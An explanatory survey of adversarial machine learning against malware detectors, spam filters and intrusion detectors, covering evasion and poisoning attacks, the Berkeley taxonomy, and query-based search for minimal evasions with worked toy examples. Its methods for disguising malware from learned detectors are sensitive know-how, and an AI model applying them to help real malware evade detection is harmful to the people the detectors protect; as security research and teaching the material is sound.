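# Adversarial machine learning and the evasion of malware detectors: the threat models of Huang et al. and Papernot et al.

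## What learned detectors do and what evasion means

Adversarial machine learning studies machine learning in settings where an opponent tries to make it fail. One of its main applications is malware detection, where malware means programs that steal data, spy on a phone's owner, run up charges or do other harm. Antivirus products match files against signatures, which are patterns from known threats, and also use machine learning to catch malware that no signature yet covers. A learned detector gets its rules from examples. Opponents can roughly work out those rules and change their files until the detector accepts them.

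Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from two papers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Ling Huang, Anthony D. Joseph and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes and examined what limits the attacker. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015, in print 2016), Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues asked how much an attacker must know to fool a deep neural network, and ranked attackers by their goals and capabilities.

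### From a file to a score

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. A malware detector is a classifier with two classes, malicious and benign. Before the detector can classify a file, software has to convert the file into features, which are a list of numbers describing it. The list always has the same length and order. The set of all possible lists is called the feature space. The files themselves belong to the problem space.

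*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a malware detector of the same name for Android phones. The detector reads an app's compiled code and its manifest, the file in which every Android app declares the permissions and hardware it needs. From these it collects strings such as permissions, sensitive system calls and network addresses. The apps in the study yielded about 545,000 different strings, and each string became a feature, set to 1 if an app contains it and 0 if not. Any single app contains very few of these strings, so nearly all its features are 0.

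These features are static because the detector reads them from the file without running it. Dynamic features come from observing the program while it runs, for instance which data it accesses and where it sends them. Dynamic analysis reveals more, but it required too much computation for a phone, so Arp and colleagues did not use it in Drebin. Drebin took about ten seconds per app on the phones of its day, but it could not examine code that an app downloads or unpacks only while running.

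Training gives every feature a weight, which is generally positive if the feature points towards malware and negative if it points towards harmless software. Drebin scores an app by adding up the weights of its features, and flags the app if the score exceeds a threshold. In FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, the largest contributions to the score were 1.12 for a function call that sends text messages and 0.84 for the permission to send them.

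An invented detector with only five features works the same way:

score = 3 × (sends text messages) + 2 × (reads the phone's identity number) + 1 × (starts when the phone boots) − 2 × (has a help page) − 1.5 × (has a language menu)

Each bracket is 1 or 0, and the detector flags any app that scores 3 or more. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), which studies attacks on Drebin, writes such a rule as f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b a constant. Setting b to −3 moves the threshold to zero without changing which apps are flagged.

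Many detectors are more complex than a simple sum. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3.2 million files in six formats and describes each file with up to 2,568 numbers, including its size, the frequency of each byte value and details of its digital signature. Its baseline classifier combines hundreds of decision trees, so no feature has a single weight, but it still gives each file one score and compares that score with a threshold to reach a verdict. Researchers also still use simple sums. Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, chose Drebin as their target because it still achieved state-of-the-art performance if retrained often.

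### Errors and the threshold

A false positive is a benign file that the detector flags, and a false negative is a malicious file that it lets through. The invented detector would flag a benign texting app that had no help page or language menu, because sending text messages alone scores 3. Similarly, most of the benign apps that the real detector Drebin flagged used text messages and sensitive data and had few features typical of benign software. Drebin's worst misses came from a family named Gappusin, whose members mainly download other malicious apps and so contain few suspicious features even when nobody has disguised them.

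Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the invented detector scans a harmless messaging app that sends texts, starts at boot and has a language menu. The app scores 3 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 and passes. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would catch any malware with that score, but it would also flag the messaging app.

A detection rate (the share of malicious files that the detector flags) means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Drebin caught 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The EMBER2024 baseline caught 94.48% at the same false positive rate, but the similarity is coincidental because the two studies used different files, platforms and testing methods.

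Whether 1% is low enough depends on the use. Arp and colleagues thought it acceptable for a phone, since the average American smartphone held 41 apps in 2012, which would mean less than one false alarm per phone. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The proportion of malware among the files matters just as much. In *TESSERACT*, a study of how researchers test malware classifiers, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) settled on 10% as a realistic share for Android apps. At that share, a detector with Drebin's error rates would raise 940 correct alarms and 90 false ones in 10,000 apps. If only one app in a thousand were malicious, the same detector would raise about 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones. People who look only at the error rates tend to miss this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

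### Training data, test data and the assumption that joins them

The weights come from training data, a collection of files each labelled malicious or benign. The learning algorithm looks for weights that separate the two groups well. The error rates above come from test data, which are labelled files the algorithm has not seen. The labels themselves come from other detectors. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded the cases in between.

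A good test result is evidence that a detector will do well on future files only if those files resemble the training data. The exact assumption is that training and test data come from the same probability distribution, so each kind of file is equally common in both, apart from chance variation. Huang and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption and regard its violation as the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms.

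A learned detector can lose accuracy even when nobody is attacking it, because new malware families appear, operating systems change, and old patterns lose their value. Arp and colleagues split their apps at random, two thirds for training and one third for testing, so the training data included apps newer than some of those in the test. Kan and colleagues argue that this kind of mixing makes a detector look better than it is, because one member of a malware family in the training data may be enough for the detector to recognize many of its relatives in the test. They collected 259,230 Android apps, trained on those from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 to 2018. They report that performance can drop by as much as 50% once such biases are removed. Joyce and colleagues trained on 52 weeks of files, tested on the next 12 weeks, and saw little decay. The two findings are compatible, since a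 classifier may well stay accurate for three months but not for four years.

An attacker breaks the assumption in a more damaging way than drift over time does. Drift isn't aimed at the detector, so much of it leaves the verdicts unchanged, whereas an attacker searches for files that the detector gets wrong. In the invented detector, a help page has a weight of −2 because harmless apps in the past usually had one and malicious apps usually did not. That pattern held only because malware authors had no reason to write help pages. The detector gives them a reason, since adding a help page lowers an app's score.

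### Evasion, poisoning and the threat model

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier mislabels it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, or an adversarial sample in Papernot et al. The table follows a malicious app through such an attack on the invented detector.

| Feature (weight) | Original app | Help page added | Language menu added too |
|---|---|---|---|
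| Sends text messages (+3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads identity number (+2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts at boot (+1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Help page (−2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Language menu (−1.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | **6** | **4** | **2.5** |
| **Verdict at threshold 3** | flagged | flagged | passes |

The app in the last column does everything the original did, but it has two added features that the detector associates with benign software. Arp and colleagues conceded that an attacker might lower Drebin's score for a malicious app by adding benign features to it. Adding features suits the attacker because it usually leaves the app's existing functions intact. Demontis and colleagues point out that removing features is much harder, since the malware may need them to work.

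A poisoning attack corrupts the training data instead, so the algorithm learns a bad classifier. If the makers of the invented detector retrained it every month on apps from the public, an attacker could submit many harmless apps that send text messages, and the weight of +3 would shrink. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens after deployment. Their taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, has the same main title as the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues, which calls poisoning a causative attack and evasion an exploratory integrity attack.

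A detector's security can only be judged against a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the table, the attacker wants one particular app to pass, knows all five weights, and can add features but not remove them. An attacker who knows everything about the model is called a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker can only submit files and observe the verdicts or scores, and would have to find the two useful additions by trial. Demontis and colleagues think a real attacker is unlikely to learn a detector's exact weights, but they test that case because it puts an upper limit on the damage.

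Evidence on malware that has evaded real products is harder to find. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first. Their baseline classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test files and 0.572 on these, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that catches all the malware without a false alarm. Part of the drop occurred because malicious files made up half of the ordinary test set but only about 2% of this one. But the same kind of classifier scored 0.899 on an even smaller group, 2,709 files from families absent from the training data, tested against the same benign files, so the rarity of malicious files cannot explain most of the drop. The results show that malware that evades one set of detectors tends to be hard for another to detect. This is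 weaker evidence than a deliberate attack on the classifier would provide, because nothing indicates that the files were designed to evade it.

### Measuring the size of a change

A threat model usually also limits how much the attacker may alter, and that limit is the perturbation budget. Stating it takes a measure of distance between the original list of features x and the altered list x′. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the differences vᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ:

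‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. With p = 2 it is L2, the ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit it approaches L∞ ("L-infinity"), the largest single difference. L0 is defined separately as the number of features that changed.

Suppose a file has the features (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and an attacker changes them to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The absolute differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.4. Two features changed, so L0 is 2. L1 is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, L2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and L∞ is 0.4.

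With yes/no features the choice of measure matters less, because every change has size 1. The attack in the table has an L0 of 2, an L1 of 2, an L2 of about 1.41 and an L∞ of 1. Any other change would also have an L∞ of 1, so an L∞ budget is useless here because it forbids every change when set below 1 and allows every change when set to 1. Limiting the number of changes works better. A budget of two changes lets the attacker evade the invented detector, but with a budget of one the detector still catches this app. This is true even if the attacker may remove features too, since the best single removal (no more text messages) brings the score down to exactly 3.

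Researchers adopted these distances largely for images, where a small distance is an imperfect proxy for a change that a human viewer would not notice. Altered malware must instead still run and do its harm. For a malware detector, the number of changes is therefore at best a rough measure of the attacker's effort. Demontis and colleagues reason that the more features an attacker must alter, the harder it becomes to keep the malware working.

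## Spam filters and the first models of evasion, 2002 to 2006

Researchers first studied evasion closely on intrusion detectors and spam filters. Formal models began to appear in 2004. Their running example is a spammer, but the same mathematics applies to a malware author.

### Imitating normal behaviour

An intrusion detector watches a computer for signs of a break-in. Many detectors of the time did this by recording system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. One of them, pH, learned which sequences of six consecutive calls a program normally makes and treated any other sequence as suspicious.

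Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, pointed out that an intruder who has taken over a program can hide harmful calls among imitations of its usual ones. They named this a mimicry attack and gave an exact condition for it. Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of sequences that do what the intruder wants, including versions padded with calls that have no effect. A mimicry attack is possible if and only if some sequence belongs to both sets (A ∩ M ≠ ∅). In their experiments, a program checked this condition in under a second.

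Wagner and Soto tried the idea on one published exploit for a file-transfer server. Their search found no way to hide the original exploit from pH, because three of its system calls always caused a mismatch. After they rewrote the exploit to do similar harm without those calls, the search found a sequence with no mismatches. This shows that pH had a blind spot, but it is weaker evidence of danger in practice, because they never ran the sequence as a real attack and tested only one exploit on one server program. In *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) independently used a different method to hide attacks from a detector of this kind.

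Mimicry requires some knowledge of what the detector treats as normal. Wagner and Soto thought an intruder could get this knowledge from other machines running the same software, because system programs behave much the same everywhere. People's email varies far more, which gave the makers of spam filters some hope that spammers would find it harder to learn what a filter treats as normal.

### Adding innocent words to spam

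The most popular statistical spam filter in those years was naive Bayes. Like the invented five-feature detector, it adds up weights and compares the sum with a threshold. The weight of a word is the logarithm of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate). The filter is called "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class.

Paul Graham, an early champion of these filters, wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spammers could get past them only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. He had argued in 2002 that adding good words would fail because the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and terms from work, which a spammer cannot know.

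John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the spam filter POPFile, tested this for a talk at MIT in 2004. According to his later account, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), he first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then included a remote image in each message that revealed whether it had arrived, and used the results to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the first filter. The recipient's private vocabulary therefore gave little protection once the sender could see which messages arrived. Blocking remote images stopped this version of the attack.

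People at the time called such tricks "Bayesian poisoning", although adding words to get one message through is evasion. Graham-Cumming also tried a real poisoning attack on a filter that retrained on its own classifications. He needed 341,700 extra one-word spams to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spams delivered, and judged the attack impractical.

Whether an attacker could evade a filter without feedback depended on the filter and the words added. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded one short spam with random dictionary words or common English words, making 1,000 versions at each length. The filter CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", accepted as legitimate 943 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words, but none of those with 100 dictionary words. With 50 common words, it accepted none and labeled 984 "unsure".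 According to Graham-Cumming's review, 50 words got the spam past SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past.

The test was small, and critics objected that its messages had almost no header information, which real filters use heavily. But when Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, reran it on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, the filter did worse at 50 words, accepting 319 messages, and it accepted 781 at 100 words. His filter had classified the unpadded spam with less certainty, so the two tests' figures are not strictly comparable.

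### A good-word experiment

The most thorough of these studies was Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them together to separate the two classes as well as possible. They set both to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to mistakes in the labels. Then they estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

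Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but the spammer needed about 850 or more. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked far better, and anyone could find them in public collections of text.

An attacker with an account behind the filter could do better still. Lowd and Meek's method turns a legitimate message into spam, one word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds one dictionary word at a time to this barely blocked message, and any word that gets it through is a good word. A longer version of the search also compares the good words with spammy ones to find the strongest. The table gives the number of added words needed, with the number of test messages in brackets.

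| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Accuracy on ordinary mail was a poor guide to security. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but it was much easier to beat with test messages because it gave some words such large negative weights that a few of them could outweigh everything else.

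Retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. With up to 100 added words per message, the attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. But the simulated spammer did not look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new lists of words.

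### Evasion as a game

Retraining responds to an attack that has already happened. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) wanted a filter that could predict attacks, and in *Adversarial Classification* they modelled the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, and measuring a feature may also have a cost. The adversary gains when a malicious input passes, but changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ has a cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ). For a spammer, this cost includes the sales lost when an advertisement is heavily altered.

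Against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the adversary's best move is a constrained minimisation. Write LO(xᵢ) for the contribution of feature i to the score, and gap(x) for the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold. The cheapest disguise x′ solves

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) subject to Σ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(x′ᵢ)] ≥ gap(x)

The adversary uses the disguise only if it costs less than the payoff from getting through. For the malicious app in the invented example, the gap is 6 − 3 = 3. If each added feature costs 1 and nothing can be removed, the lowest-cost disguise is a help page plus a language menu, which lowers the score by 3.5 at a cost of 2. With many features and unequal costs, this becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, but Dalvi and colleagues give a fast method that gets as close to the optimal solution as desired.

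The improved filter reasons backwards from this. When an input x′ arrives, the filter needs the probability that a malicious input would look like x′ after the adversary has finished with it:

P_A(x′ | malicious) = Σ P(x | malicious), summed over every x that the adversary would send as x′

An app with all five features passes the original detector. The improved detector also counts the chance that the app started out as a plainly malicious one without the help page and menu, so it rates the app as much more suspicious. But the formula also assigns a probability of zero to an undisguised malicious app that the adversary could easily have disguised, because a rational adversary would never send it. Taken literally, this means the filter would accept such an app. Dalvi and colleagues mention only the benefit, that harmless messages resembling undisguised spam no longer set off false alarms.

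They tested the filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, counting a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed spam. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spams when nobody altered them and all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words. The improved filter missed 93 of the altered messages and raised no false alarms. It did less well when the adversary replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spams, while naive Bayes missed 408.

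These gains are large, but the filter faced the opponent its designers had assumed. In the model, both sides know each other's costs and payoffs, and the adversary knows every weight of the original filter but does not suspect that it has been replaced. The designers assume that the adversary always picks the disguise with the lowest cost and has not tampered with the training data. Dalvi and colleagues admit that complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. They also let both sides keep adapting over many rounds. In the word-adding version, the game never settled, because words that spammers had overused lost their value, fell out of use and then became good words again.

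### Searching for the cheapest evasion

In a separate paper, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker knows the features but not the weights, and learns by submitting inputs and seeing whether they pass. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it accepts, plus an ideal input xᵃ, such as the spam that would sell best. The cost of any other input x is

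a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵃᵢ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that passes.

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds an input of minimal cost within a limited number of queries. That number may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs. The family is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm always gets within a factor k of the minimal cost within the same query limit.

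For linear classifiers with continuous features, they proved that the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. The attacker finds a point near the boundary, then varies each feature in turn to see how far it must move before the classification changes, which reveals the relative weights. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. If the invented detector's features were continuous and removing anything had too high a cost, this evasion would be an app with slightly more than one and a half help pages. As this example shows, an optimum in feature space may not correspond to any real file.

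Yes/no features are harder to learn because the attacker cannot change them by small amounts. Deciding whether a given feature can affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. But the attacker can find a good evasion without deciding this. Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with yes/no features are ACRE 2-learnable if every change counts equally. Their algorithm starts from the accepted input and undoes its differences from the ideal one wherever the result still passes. It then tries to replace two of the remaining changes with a single different one. If an evasion with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of these replacements would succeed, so when the algorithm can make no more improvements, its evasion has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

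Suppose the attacker facing the invented detector starts from a harmless app with only a help page and a language menu, and wants an app that sends texts, reads the identity number and starts at boot. The two apps differ in all five features.

| Query | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add text messages | −0.5 | passes, keep |
| Add reading the identity number | 1.5 | passes, keep |
| Add starting at boot | 2.5 | passes, keep |
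| Remove the help page | 4.5 | flagged, undo |
| Remove the language menu | 4 | flagged, undo |

Two changes from the ideal app remain. The attacker tries undoing both and removing one of the three malicious features instead. This takes three more queries and fails each time. The search ends after eight queries with the fewest changes that evade detection, and the attacker has not learned any of the weights.

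The result depends on the order of the changes, however. If the attacker begins by removing the help page and the menu, the same algorithm ends with an app that reads the identity number but neither sends texts nor starts at boot. This app is also two changes away from the ideal app, so it counts as equally good under the model, though it is useless to someone who makes money from premium-rate texts. Counting the removal of a vital feature as a larger change would fix this, but the factor-of-two guarantee holds only when all changes count equally.

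Lowd and Meek also ran the algorithm on their Hotmail filters, 1,000 times for each filter and word list. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker never found a starting point near the boundary. In the rest, the result was usually within 17% of the minimal cost and never more than 50% above it. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median run against naive Bayes took 261,000 queries and the worst took nearly 6.5 million. A list of 1,000 common words reduced the median to 25,000, which is still a lot of emails to send to disguise one message. Lowd and Meek note that they designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to use few queries.

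### Beyond linear classifiers

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010, in print 2012) extended the theory to classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the accepted ones form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag everything outside. Nelson and colleagues showed that near-optimal evasion doesn't require learning the whole boundary, which for a general convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

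The case where the flagged set is convex shows why. Suppose cost is the L1 distance from the attacker's ideal input. The inputs within cost C then form a diamond whose corners are the inputs with a single feature moved up or down by C. With 100 features there are 200 corners. If the detector flags every corner, it also flags everything between them, because the flagged set is convex, so no evasion has a cost of C or less. If one corner passes, the attacker has an evasion of cost C. Either way, the range of possible minimal costs shrinks, and the attacker repeats the test with a new C. If the range starts at 1 to 16, five rounds, or at most 1,000 queries, bring the attacker within 10% of the minimum. Nelson and colleagues prove that evasion under L1 costs is also efficient when the accepted set is convex, with a different algorithm.

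Other distance measures can make the search much harder. Under L2, the inputs within a given distance form a round ball with no corners. If the set of flagged inputs is convex, flagged queries on the ball's surface rule out the region between them, but an accepted input could still lie in the parts of the ball that bulge out beyond that region. The number of queries needed to rule out all these parts grows exponentially with the number of features, so no efficient method can guarantee finding an evasion near the minimum L2 distance against every detector with a convex flagged set.

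These theorems imply that keeping a detector's weights secret is weak protection if attackers can submit as many inputs as they like. The hardness result for L2 is little reassurance, because it concerns the worst detector in a large family and an attacker who insists on a nearly minimal change. Many attackers would accept any change that works. The theorems also don't measure how much an attacker must change the malware to evade detection. They concern the number of queries needed to find the smallest change that works, and for a well-built detector even that change might break the malware.

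The model also makes assumptions that favor the attacker and that a defender can exploit. It assumes that the detector never changes during the search and that the attacker can submit any list of features, whereas a malware author has to build a file for each query. Huang and colleagues later listed more obstacles like these. Nelson and colleagues add that their queries are not covert, because the search starts from the input the attacker wants to get through, so anyone watching the queries could easily infer the attacker's goal.

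## Huang et al. and the Berkeley taxonomy, 2006 to 2011

By 2005 researchers had published many attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors but had no common way to describe them. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed one over the next five years. One member, Blaine Nelson, had helped build a detector that watched outgoing email for signs that a virus had infected the sender's computer. The detector adapted quickly to new viruses, but Nelson (2010) recalls in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that he doubted it would stay secure for long, because virus authors adapt too.

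Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) published the first version of the taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. They asked how an opponent might make a learned intrusion detector fail, and sorted the possible attacks along three axes. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) rewrote the scheme as a formal game with costs and used it to classify attacks others had published. Huang and colleagues (2011) added privacy and a fuller account of what an attacker can change and know.

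### The three axes

The first axis, influence, separates attacks by whether they affect the training data. A causative attack does so to alter what the classifier learns, while an exploratory attack targets the trained classifier, either by sending it inputs or by analysing it offline.

The second axis is the type of security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, so it produces false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually false positives, that people can no longer use the system. A privacy attack extracts confidential information from the classifier, such as details of its training data.

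Specificity, the third axis, is a continuous scale. It runs from targeted attacks, in which the attacker cares about one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker accepts any error of the desired kind.

Without privacy attacks, the axes give eight classes. The table gives an example of each using the invented five-feature detector, assuming for the causative attacks that its makers retrain it on apps from the public.

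| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Submit harmless apps that share the features of one planned malicious app, so that the app later passes | Submit malware that shares the features of a rival's app, so that the detector later flags the rival |
| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Submit many harmless texting apps, so that texting malware in general passes | Submit malware with help pages and language menus, so that the detector flags harmless apps in general |
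| **Exploratory, targeted** | Add a help page and a language menu to one malicious app | Get suspicious but harmless functions into a component that a rival's app uses |
| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Try many malicious apps and release whichever passes | Flood the scanner with files that take a long time to analyse |

Researchers had already demonstrated some of these attacks on systems that learn to recognise worms and viruses. Barreno and colleagues describe a causative integrity attack by James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song on Polygraph, which learned signatures for malicious programs that change their appearance. The attacker puts the same irrelevant features into every malicious sample that reaches the training data. One of Polygraph's learners looks for features that all the samples share, so the signature it produces requires the irrelevant ones. The attacker then leaves those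 features out of later malicious programs, and the signature no longer matches them.

Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok attacked the availability of Autograph, a program that generated rules for blocking worms. Their machine first scanned the network, as an infected machine would, so that Autograph marked it as suspicious. The machine then sent traffic that resembled legitimate requests, and Autograph learned to block the legitimate requests.

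Exploratory availability attacks on the learning component were rare. Barreno and colleagues suspect that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to disable a service.

The division between attacks on training and attacks on a finished model is still in use. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) applies it to tools that detect when malware has drifted from a classifier's training data.

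### Privacy as a third violation

Suppose a company trains a malware detector partly on its customers' private documents. Someone who can query the detector or obtain its weights might be able to work out what one of those documents contained. The leak does not make the detector misclassify anything, so Huang and colleagues treat privacy separately from integrity and availability.

The protection they discuss is differential privacy, a limit on how much any single training record can affect what a system releases. Let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that differ in one record, and let M be a procedure that releases some result t, such as a classifier's weights. M has ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every result,

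log [Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t)] ≤ ε

With ε = 0.1, replacing one customer's document can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Even an observer who knows all the other documents therefore learns very little about that one. M usually achieves this by adding random noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. Huang and colleagues suspected that randomness would also help against integrity and availability attacks, but they knew of few positive results.

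### The game between defender and attacker

The taxonomy says what kind of attack is under discussion. The game adds the order of events. In the version by Huang and colleagues it runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses a procedure A(train) for tampering with the training data and a procedure A(eval) for tampering with later inputs.
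3. The defender collects the training data D(train), including anything that A(train) has put there, and learns a classifier f = H(D(train)).
4. The classifier receives the evaluation data D(eval), which A(eval) has influenced. For each input x, the players compare the verdict f(x) with the true label y.

In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not use A(train), the procedure for tampering with training data, and can influence only the evaluation data, D(eval). In a causative attack, the attacker can also change the learned detector, f, and may combine A(train) with the evaluation-stage procedure, A(eval), first weakening the detector and then sending files that exploit the weakness.

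The game that Barreno and colleagues had defined ends with a total cost to the defender, Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over the evaluation data. The other two axes determine how C assigns costs. False negatives have the high costs in an integrity attack, and false positives have them in an availability attack. Specificity determines how widely the costs are spread. Suppose a detector misses two malicious apps out of five. If the attacker would be happy with any of the five, each miss might cost the defender 1, for a total of 2. If the attacker cares about only one app, missing that app might cost 100 and missing any other 0, so the same two misses would cost 100 or 0 in total, depending on whether that app is among them.

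The attacker moves second here and may adapt A(eval) to the finished classifier f. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the defender moves second, adjusting the filter while the spammer is still targeting the old one. The Berkeley order is harder on the defender and seems to fit antivirus software better, since a malware author can usually obtain the current product before releasing anything.

### Retraining as a weakness

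The game can also repeat, with the defender retraining after each round. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues worked out how far an attacker can exploit this retraining against a very simple detector. The detector accepts any input within a fixed distance of the average of its training data, so the accepted inputs form a sphere. When it retrains, it adds to that data only inputs it has accepted.

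To get a forbidden input accepted, the attacker submits points at the edge of the sphere, on the side nearest that input. The average shifts towards them, the sphere moves with it, and the attacker repeats the step from the new edge. If the detector starts with N ordinary points and the centre has to move by D times the sphere's radius, the number of attack points M satisfies

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 ordinary points, moving the sphere by one radius takes at least about 1,700 attack points, and moving it by three radii takes about 19,000. These figures hold even if the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data.

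The exponential growth favours the defender, but it depends on the detector never discarding old data. Huang and colleagues pointed out that such a detector also responds less and less to legitimate change. A malware detector has to keep up with new software and new malware families, so its makers may not be able to keep all the old data. Huang and colleagues regarded secure retraining as an open problem.

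### What the attacker can change

An attacker who could rewrite all the training data could make a detector learn almost anything, so an analysis has to limit the attacker's control over the data. Huang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the insertion model, the attacker can add a small number of data points with any content. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the points, but only to a limited degree.

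A spammer fits the insertion model, because a spammer can write any message but can get only a limited number into a filter's training data. A malware author who uploads files to a public collection fits it too. The alteration model suits a system that measures the total traffic on a network every few minutes. An attacker cannot add a time slot or control what everyone else sends, but can add some traffic to many slots. In evasion, a perturbation budget is a limit on alteration applied to a single file.

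There is an older theorem about how much insertion a learner can withstand. According to Barreno and colleagues, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training data can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 1%, that fraction is just under 1%. The theorem concerns the worst case, so an attacker who controls 1% of the data will not necessarily defeat a particular detector.

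The application also limits what an attacker can do. The sender of an email controls its text but not its exact arrival time or the information that mail servers add on the way. A malware author can put almost any text into a file but cannot sign it with another company's key without stealing the key. Huang and colleagues also thought it hard to trick people into labelling spam as legitimate, but easier to get them to label a strange message as spam, so they studied availability attacks on a spam filter rather than integrity attacks. Their reasoning applied to filters used by individuals and small organisations, whereas on a public webmail service many users may be spammers who mislabel messages on purpose.

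### What the attacker knows

Huang and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into three parts: the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century military cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. A single leak can undo the protection of a system that depends on many secrets, so modern cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only a key secret.

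The principle applies most clearly to the algorithm, which designers should assume the attacker knows. Keeping the random starting point for training secret, like a key, adds no security if most starting points lead to much the same classifier.

It is less clear whether a designer can keep features secret. Barreno and colleagues thought in 2006 that this might be possible in a system with few installations. Huang and colleagues were more cautious, because many applications use standard features, and an attacker may be able to approximate specialised features with simpler ones.

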